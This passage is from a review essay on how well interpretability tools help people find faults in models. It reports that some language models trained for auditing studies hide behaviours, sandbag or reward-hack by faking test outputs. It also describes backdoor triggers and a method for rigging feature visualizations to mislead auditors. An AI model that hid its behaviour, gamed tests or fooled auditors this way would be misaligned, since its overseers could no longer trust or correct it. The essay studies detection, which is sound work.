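| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Duplicated categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | 1 |

Participants got credit for finding a problem if their answer to the relevant question mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing. Even with this lenient scoring, the average participant found only 2.5 of the six problems, yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the visualizations at 5.6 out of 7.

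The two problems that most participants noticed are weak evidence about the visualizations. Anyone might doubt a model trained on 1994 data without looking at a chart, and the question itself practically suggests that doubt. The other four problems were all in the data, and the 11 participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44.

### The spike at age 38

One participant, P9, looked at the plot for age and said that 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income. P9 added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

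The spike came from ages that the researchers had altered. In a tool paper, the practitioner's comment would still read like a successful insight, because the practitioner picked out a specific, unexpected detail and credited the tool with revealing it. Suppose that a dataset has 250 people aged 38, of whom 80 (32%) earn more than $50,000. If someone changes the ages of another 250 high earners to 38, the share rises to 330 out of 500 (66%), and a model trained on this data will learn to associate being 38 with a high income.

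P9 correctly read the plot, which accurately showed that the model favoured people aged 38. P9's mistake was to accept the pattern as sensible, when there is no good reason for income to jump at 38 and fall back at 39. The valuable insight would have been that something was wrong with the data. P9 came close to it with "not sure why", which might have earned credit under the lenient scoring.

Counting the people of each age would have exposed the problem, since in the made-up example the number of people aged 38 doubles while the numbers at neighbouring ages stay the same. Another participant, P8, did run several tests on the data but drew the wrong conclusion from them: "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" P8 then gave the highest confidence ratings. The test and the SHAP plot agreed because both depended on the same altered ages. New data might not have helped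 either, if the same software had filled in its missing ages the same way.

Some participants also trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to the plots. P8 guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". P4 was more sceptical and objected that different plots used different scales. Many of the others missed this flaw and misjudged how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

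### A survey with shuffled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the normal charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the features that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most.

Some of the results favour the practitioners. Those who saw shuffled charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, so their confidence depended at least partly on what the charts showed. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them better (a correlation of 0.49).

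But shuffling the names did not make people significantly more likely to voice suspicions or less likely to call the model ready for use. Across all conditions, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale. For each of the three kinds of chart, at most 5.6% of people accurately described what the score axis meant.

Experience helped on average, but not in every case. One participant with four years in machine learning saw no "red flags" in the shuffled charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties. Kaur and colleagues had not planned their analysis of experience in advance, so the finding needs confirming.

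Neither study used a neural network. The models were a generalized additive model and a collection of decision trees, and both made predictions from a table with columns such as age and occupation. The results are good evidence that data scientists can accept a suspicious pattern because a chart displays it clearly, but they don't provide an error rate for people inspecting neural networks.

### Whether the tools helped at all

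*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the study of 11 data scientists had no baseline. Four participants noticed the badly filled-in ages, but it is unknown how many would have noticed them from the data alone.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison. In the study, 119 practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. A control group used an ordinary programming notebook. The others also had either static charts like those in the earlier study or interactive tools from Google and Microsoft. People with static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The interactive tools did not solve the problem, and people found that they took more effort to use.

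The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People get a plausible answer quickly from a chart and stop there, which fits P9's remark. The tools might therefore do less harm if people had a reason to keep looking. Unlike in the 2020 survey, experience did not seem to protect anyone. These questions tested general understanding rather than the ability to find a planted fault, so the result can't be compared directly with the count of 2.5 problems out of six.

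### Faulty image classifiers

Researchers have run similar tests on neural networks. According to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), researchers commonly show people the predictions of a model with a known bug, along with explanations, and ask whether they would trust the model. A control group sees only the predictions.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling networks that identify dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, the network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. Some networks were sound. Others had been trained on wrongly labelled photographs, had learned to rely on the background, had lost the trained weights in their top layer,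 or had to classify breeds they had never been trained on.

Participants rejected most of the faulty networks, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Networks trained on wrongly labelled data, for example, got a median rating of 1 or 2, depending on the type of saliency map, and participants overwhelmingly gave the predictions as their reason.

The network that relied on backgrounds was the best test of the maps. Most participants made the correct and useful observation that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three types of map, and some participants still recommended the network. Participants noticed the problem but were not sure that it was a reason to reject the network. Adebayo and colleagues caution that using dog breeds may have made it unusually easy to judge the network by its predictions,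 and that people might use the maps more in a field they know less about.

In a second study, some of the same researchers tested whether it matters that people know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a signal unrelated to the task, such as a text tag in the corner of the image. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had classified as something else and measured how often the network switched to the class associated with the tag. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal they tested.

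They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned some of them that the network might rely on such signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control group, only the predictions. Besides saliency maps, the explanations were concept scores, which estimate how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has named in advance, and lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median willingness to recommend each network, again from 1 to 5:

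| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both concept scores and a warning rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. Their conclusion is right if the aim is to stop people from using a bad network, but the median ratings suggest that the explanations helped somewhat. People who saw only predictions rated the faulty network at 4 even after a warning, while those with saliency maps rated it at 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a milder view, arguing that some explanations may reveal signals that nobody suspected.

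The saliency maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. The four types of map scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for dog-breed networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for networks that ignored it. An engineer who saw a bright patch over the tag could hardly tell whether the network relied on it.

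The effect of the warning is another reason to be careful with demonstrations before a session, because showing participants how a tool reveals a network's reliance on the background amounts to warning them.

### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults that people could name. They trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer for each of 12 triggers. It labelled pictures with a smiley-face sticker "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and pictures containing a fork "cicada" 31% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, for instance to the texture of elephant skin.

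Ordinary test photographs won't reveal a fault like this unless some of them contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine methods that create images from scratch, including several kinds of feature visualization. Each method produced pictures that pushed the network towards the wrong answer, and the researchers hoped people would recognize the trigger in them. A thousand people then tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. A different group of a hundred saw each method's pictures, and the remaining hundred saw the pictures from all nine.

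The best methods did considerably better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. No method worked for the style triggers. Combining all the methods gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin. Some of the most familiar displays did badly. Pictures of individual neurons inside the network helped less than pictures made for the wrong answer itself, perhaps because the network uses many neurons at once to recognize a trigger, and because some of the chosen neurons had little to do with it.

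Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. Most were little or no better at locating the trigger than an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

This was easier than real debugging in several ways. Participants chose from a list that included the right answer, and the software had already been given the wrong answer to investigate. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers very strongly. However, the researchers acknowledge that 12 triggers and one style of question are a narrow basis for judging a tool, so a method that failed here might still be useful for something else.

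### Hidden behaviours in language models

Most recent tests of this kind involve language models. Researchers train a model to have some behaviour and to hide it, then see whether an investigator can identify the behaviour. The investigator is often an AI agent rather than a person. People are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. An agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which is again a fairly lenient standard. The researchers ran the agent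 16 times on each model with each tool.

With nothing but the ability to chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. This is the baseline that a tool has to beat, and the three best tools beat it without any access to the model's internals:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside its usual chat format, reached 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%.
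- Prefilling, in which the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer, reached 51.6%.

In each case a helper model generated many varied inputs. When the agent had to generate the inputs itself, these tools were no better than chatting.

Tools that used the internals helped only with some of the models, as the average for five of them shows:

| How researchers trained the behaviour | Training against confessing | Success compared with chatting |
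|---|---|---|
| With documents describing it | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| With example conversations | Milder | About the same |
| With documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| With example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points lower |

The two strongest of these five tools each beat chatting on 8 of the 14 behaviours. One was activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other altered the activations to encourage confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. Altering the activations to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

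A single success can be misleading, as one model from the same tests shows. The model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, where it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government and then asked the model about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Across all the models, sparse autoencoders hardly helped.

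The agent also failed in some of the ways people do. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easier than thinking of the right one. Similarly, only one of the 11 data scientists who could see the duplicated job categories noticed anything odd.

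Human teams have had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues summarize, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities first classified one of five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. On a second attempt, the team classified two of five correctly.

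*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out a planted behaviour whose trigger is unknown, by slightly retraining the model on a small, fixed set of examples. The paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

When a fault is planted, the correct answer is known, but the planting may leave traces that a natural fault would not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same behaviours in different ways. They used seven methods to train 61 small language models to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same behaviour mostly showed it about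 equally often.

How easily four tools could reveal the behaviour still varied greatly with the training method, and it also depended on the behaviour and the original model. The most realistic method, which mixed the behaviour into a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. The tools usually did much worse on models that had learned a behaviour from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current tests of this kind are a doubtful guide to how well tools would work on behaviours that arise naturally.

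Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, planted no faults. Their software searches a language model's answers, mostly to real users' messages, for surprising behaviour, then edits the message to find the cause. In one case, a model called Gemma explained a short program that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the program returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The program's author had given the inputs the misleading names "max" and "min". When the software renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

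Researchers can establish correct answers about a natural behaviour by editing a conversation and measuring how much the behaviour's frequency changes. Karvonen and colleagues showed an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it had shifted the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

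Agents did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. This held for two models under study and for agents from three companies, including one much stronger than the agent in AuditBench. It also held after another AI system spent a night searching for better instructions and settings for each tool. The tools sometimes led an agent to the right answer, but they misled it or missed the relevant information about as often.

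Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the same kinds of tools do better on planted behaviours. A model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word in its activations when nothing in the conversation has mentioned it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the conversation itself. The tools would show that Gemma was representing a maximum and a minimum, which anyone could see from the program, but they almost never stated that the names had caused the mistake. The tool that writes sentences wrote that one thing caused another for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

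The agents were not allowed to edit the conversation or alter the activations, because they could then have run the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. An engineer debugging Gemma can do both, and renaming two inputs is a better way to find the cause than reading activations. The tools would be most useful for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test and did not say so. But nobody has known answers to those questions to check the tools against.

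## Visualizations that show patterns the network does not have

The plot that P9 misjudged in the income study represented the model accurately. Other displays show patterns that come from outside the network, such as from the drawing software or the input examples. An expert can describe such a display correctly and still be wrong about the network. Researchers check for this problem using a null model, a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. If the display looks much the same for the null model, the pattern is not evidence of anything the network learned.

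### Clusters that a projection exaggerates

The engineer who saw four clumps in random numbers was looking at a t-SNE plot. To draw one, the software first turns the distances from each point i to the others into probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, the sum covers every point except i, and σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The software picks σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the analyst sets. It then moves the points on the plane until probabilities calculated from the plot match these as closely as possible.

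The formula depends only on the differences between squared distances. Adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), so no probability changes. Suppose two groups of photographs have squared distances of about 1 within each group and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, and two separate clusters are a fair picture. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by only 0.4%. The software still starts from the same probabilities and can draw the same two clusters.

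*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) includes a plot that shows two obvious clusters, although the points in the data are all almost equally far apart. Another plot shows a shapeless blob, although the data split easily into two groups except for one point placed to disrupt the plot. In another, two neat clusters appear although a third of the data are outliers.

A second engineer would count the same clumps because she would be looking at the same picture. Redrawing the plot can sometimes expose false clusters, since t-SNE and UMAP usually involve some randomness. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters change from run to run on some datasets, but on others the plot is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. The paper also describes a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers, which drew criticism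 for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The seemingly well-defined clusters were an artefact of UMAP, and nothing in the plot indicated this.

t-SNE has a good defence. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the method recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data, and the 2025 paper accepts this. But an engineer looking at a plot needs the reverse guarantee, that clusters on the screen are well separated in the data, and the proof doesn't give her that.

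Plots made with t-SNE and UMAP are a bigger problem for visualization tools than for science in general. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) examined biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers in these fields use simple projections such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. Visual analytics systems tend to use the more complicated methods. In all four fields, researchers used projections to confirm ideas as well as to explore, which may, according to the paper, lead to spurious interpretations.

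### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are supposed to explain. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the top layers down, until nothing it had learned was left. They recomputed the maps at each stage.

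Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating gradients, hardly changed, even when it was combined with GradCAM. With Guided Backpropagation and the combined method, a working classifier and a network that could not classify anything produced similar maps.

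Another group of methods, which multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness or do something similar, gave mixed results. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient. The digit's pixels are close to 1, so the map shows the gradients in the shape of the digit, even if the gradients are random. With a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after several stages of randomization. But the correlation between the signed values before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately, so the map no longer distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it.

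In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake some of the other maps for legitimate explanations.

An ornithologist shown one of these bird maps might well say that the network relies on the head and beak. A colleague would probably agree, because the map traces a bird and they both know which parts identify the species. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. They found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

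Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defended Guided Backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that most of the test images show one object in the centre and little else. Even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so similar maps could be correct for both the trained and the random network.

Researchers built tasks with known answers to test visualization methods. In one task, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a network to name the object from one group of classes, which included espresso, and to ignore the other object. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a random network.

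This shows that the method can reflect what a network has learned. It doesn't help the ornithologist, whose photograph contains a single bird. The evidence is also mostly example maps judged by eye. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map can't explain a network it doesn't depend on, but they object that the randomization check, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

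Researchers have since repaired some methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the multiplication by brightness, so that the shape of a handwritten 3 disappears from the map of a network trained on random labels. The check is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps from its own image classifier and reports that they change greatly when the weights are random. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it marks the right pixels.

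### A neuron with three meanings

Sometimes the pattern comes from the examples shown rather than the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran a large collection of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten that activated a given neuron most.

The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. An engineer who saw them would say that the neuron responds to song titles, or perhaps to questions with that structure. But when the researchers ran the same network on sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. When they ran it on a collection of novels, the top sentences described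 people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then measured how easily people find such patterns. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons in the layer), or random sentences.

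| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

A second expert would almost certainly have agreed with the engineer, because annotators disagreed about only 8% of the neurons. The sentences usually did have something in common, as the annotators thought. But the annotators found patterns just as often for random directions, so a pattern in the top ten sentences is very weak evidence that a particular neuron has a meaning.

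Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mostly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the far end of the same direction holds a different group of similar sentences in each dataset. The illusion remained after the researchers removed the most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences, which they had suspected of causing it because those sentences filled 48% of the top places. They also blame the annotators' imagination, because some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

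The same paper contains the best defence of reading neurons. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each common word appeared in each group. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups about 1.7% of the time (2 / 5!), but it did so 23% to 30% of the time, depending on the dataset. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the trend was steady in all four datasets. If the datasets were independent, this would happen by chance less than once in ten million times, so some neurons do track something across very different kinds of text. The words were often ordinary ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", whose trends nobody would have noticed from reading ten sentences.

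The experiment covers mainly the last layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold for other models or layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend trying several datasets, which is sensible and easy to do. Later work found related problems. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), for example, warns that common ways of interpreting a network can lead to misleading conclusions.

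### Feature visualizations that show the wrong object

Feature visualization doesn't require choosing a dataset, because the software generates the image. But that image is very different from a photograph, and a network can process the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this to build a network whose feature visualizations show whatever the researchers choose.

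Their method adds a few neurons to a trained image classifier. Suppose that neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to donuts. A small extra classifier, E, outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The new neurons are

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number, say 100. Given a photograph of feathers, F might be 8, D 0 and E 1. Then B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8, so neuron A behaves exactly like the feather neuron. While the visualization software is building an image, E is 0. The large number now suppresses C instead of B, so A equals D, and the software gradually produces a donut.

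The researchers did this to every neuron in the last layer, so that each one displayed another neuron's picture. They could also make the neurons display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a second method, which needs no extra classifier, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without changing that network's accuracy.

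Anyone shown the picture would say that neuron A detects donuts, and a second expert would have no reason to disagree, because the picture clearly looks like a donut. They would choose the same label if the software were run again. They would discover the mistake only by measuring the neuron's response to photographs of donuts and feathers.

This is sabotage, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the situation may rarely be plausible. It matters if, for example, a company wants to hide something from a regulator who audits its network with feature visualizations. Their experiment on an unaltered network is more relevant to everyone else. They fed the visualizations for each class back into the network and compared the resulting activations with those from photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, activations from a "cat" visualization were no more similar to those from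 cat photographs than activations from photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

"Don't trust your eyes: on the (un)reliability of feature visualizations" concludes that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This is a fair objection to using a visualization to show how a network gets from a photograph to an answer. It is weaker evidence against an expert's label for a neuron, because a visualization could activate a "cat" neuron through an unusual path in the network and still correctly show that the neuron responds to cats.

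Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no method based on maximally activating images can guarantee reliable predictions about an arbitrary network. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x and x²⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. Someone who knows only these extremes can't tell the functions apart, but at x = 0.8 the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.01. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often visualizations of real networks mislead people.

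Olah and others, who developed the standard technique for feature visualization, wrote in a 2017 article that it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues quote this line, but they agree that the pictures are useful for exploration and recommend looking at real examples alongside them. In the experiment with hidden triggers, the best synthetic images helped people identify the trigger more often than guessing would, so the pictures can contain real information about a network.

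### Readable features in random language models

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, while each autoencoder feature is meant to have one meaning. The labels given to these features often look convincing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether they would look just as convincing for a language model that had learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

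The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. For each model, they made several null models. Some had random weights throughout, and others kept only the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment when it enters the network. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these models. A large language model then labelled 100 features per autoencoder, based on the text that activated each feature most. To score a label, the researchers showed the language model passages with certain words marked and asked whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

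The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. They fell almost to chance only in a control condition that gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

The control suggests that the readable features come from the input words. An untrained network still receives the same numbers for "papers" each time the word occurs. Its random layers scramble those numbers in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that marks the word. One feature from an untrained network responded to "papers". Its label described written documents, such as academic papers and court documents, although the top example was about abrasive papers. A feature from another random network responded to "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size.

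The first feature responds to the word "papers", which is highlighted in every one of its top examples. An engineer reading those examples would reasonably call it a feature for documents, and a second engineer would see the same highlighted word and agree. But the network's weights were random numbers, so they would be mistaken to think the network had learned a concept of documents.

Heap and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders against the strongest reading of this result. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but they changed the title to blame the scores. They found that features from random networks mostly respond to one or a few words, whereas features from the later layers of trained networks respond to a wider range of words. Some of these broader features had accurate labels, as one would expect of an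 abstract concept. They also acknowledge contrary evidence. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks, and in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the opposite null model. They kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). This version's labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Labels from the partly random autoencoders included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

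With a similarity limit of 0.8, a direction can still have a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which may be enough to pick out a concept. When the researchers held fixed the part that decides when each feature is active, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. So training the autoencoder matters, though less than its users might assume.

More surprisingly, the partly random version also did as well as an ordinary autoencoder on an intervention test, scoring 0.73 to the ordinary one's 0.72. The researchers edited the features for "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan while still saying its people speak French. An expert who edits a feature and sees the predicted change has therefore learned something about the model, but not necessarily that the autoencoder found a unit the model uses.

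Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check the autoencoders against a ground truth that real models lack. In the more realistic of two tests, some features were much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth type recovered 43%, and in the simpler test, where all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%. Like Heap and colleagues, the researchers criticize the evaluations and say their findings are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

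### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to follow the photographs. The researchers had made many comparisons and deliberately not corrected for them, to show that this can produce false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They applied PCA to each layer and tested whether a sentence's position along each resulting direction correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. They then drew a grid of layers and directions and coloured each cell where the p-value was below 0.05.

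With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to colour a cell, and about 30 cells in a grid of 600 would reach that level by chance. An engineer who noticed several coloured cells in one layer would naturally say that the layer represents sentiment. A second engineer would see the same cells, and she would get the same grid if she repeated the analysis on the same sentences.

The revised paper calls this the easy case because correcting for multiple comparisons removes it. The researchers left out the correction on purpose and do not expect the individual correlations to survive it. Testing on new reviews would also show that most of the coloured cells are spurious.

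A harder case, which would survive both checks, comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to predict a review's sentiment from a layer's activations. It did better than chance even on the random network. This is probably not luck, because the random network receives the same numbers for "awful" every time, as it does for "papers". Information about the words therefore passes through, and the probe can use it. When the researchers compared a trained BERT with 100 random versions, probes on every trained layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. An expert would be right to say that sentiment can be read from a layer, but to claim that the network computed it, she needs to show that a probe does better on the trained network than on a random one.

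Better methods may fix some of these faults, as defenders of particular methods could argue. Researchers did improve saliency maps, but they knew the new maps were better because they had compared them with maps of randomized networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about other repairs. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. An engineer can reasonably use an uncorrected grid to decide which layer to study first, provided she doesn't publish the coloured cells as findings.

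## The case for qualitative evidence

A display can help an engineer decide which layer to study first, but Olah and Jermyn (2024) make a bolder claim in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They study neural networks at Anthropic, and they argue that what researchers see inside a network can be a result in its own right, and can also be a safer guide than numbers nobody fully understands yet.

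### Why a young field has to look

A single number can help researchers choose between two known hypotheses, but it rarely leads them to a new one. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to decide between general relativity and a rival theory because they can work out where the predictions differ. Olah and Jermyn contrast this with a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain why the Sun shines, who could have tested every hypothesis he had and still failed, because nobody had discovered nuclear physics. They think research on the inside of networks is at a similar stage, since researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to divide a network into features.

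Summary statistics can also hide differences that matter. The standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same averages, spreads and correlation. When plotted, the first is a scattered line, the second is a smooth curve, and the third is an almost perfect line with one stray point that weakens the correlation. In the fourth, a single distant point creates the whole correlation. Average label scores for sparse autoencoders could mislead in the same way, since an average of 0.7 might come from labels that all score 0.7, or from 70% that score 1 and 30% that score 0.

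Olah and Jermyn are especially critical of papers that define a metric, assert that it stands for some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. Error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about networks, gives examples of this problem. Researchers may delete part of a network, see no effect and conclude that the network doesn't represent something, when the representation is spread over many parts.

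### A metric that misled its authors

Olah and Jermyn's own example comes from training sparse autoencoders, which requires a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. The usual penalty is proportional to a feature's activation x, so it also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt to avoid this with a different penalty:

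(A / B) · tanh(Bx)

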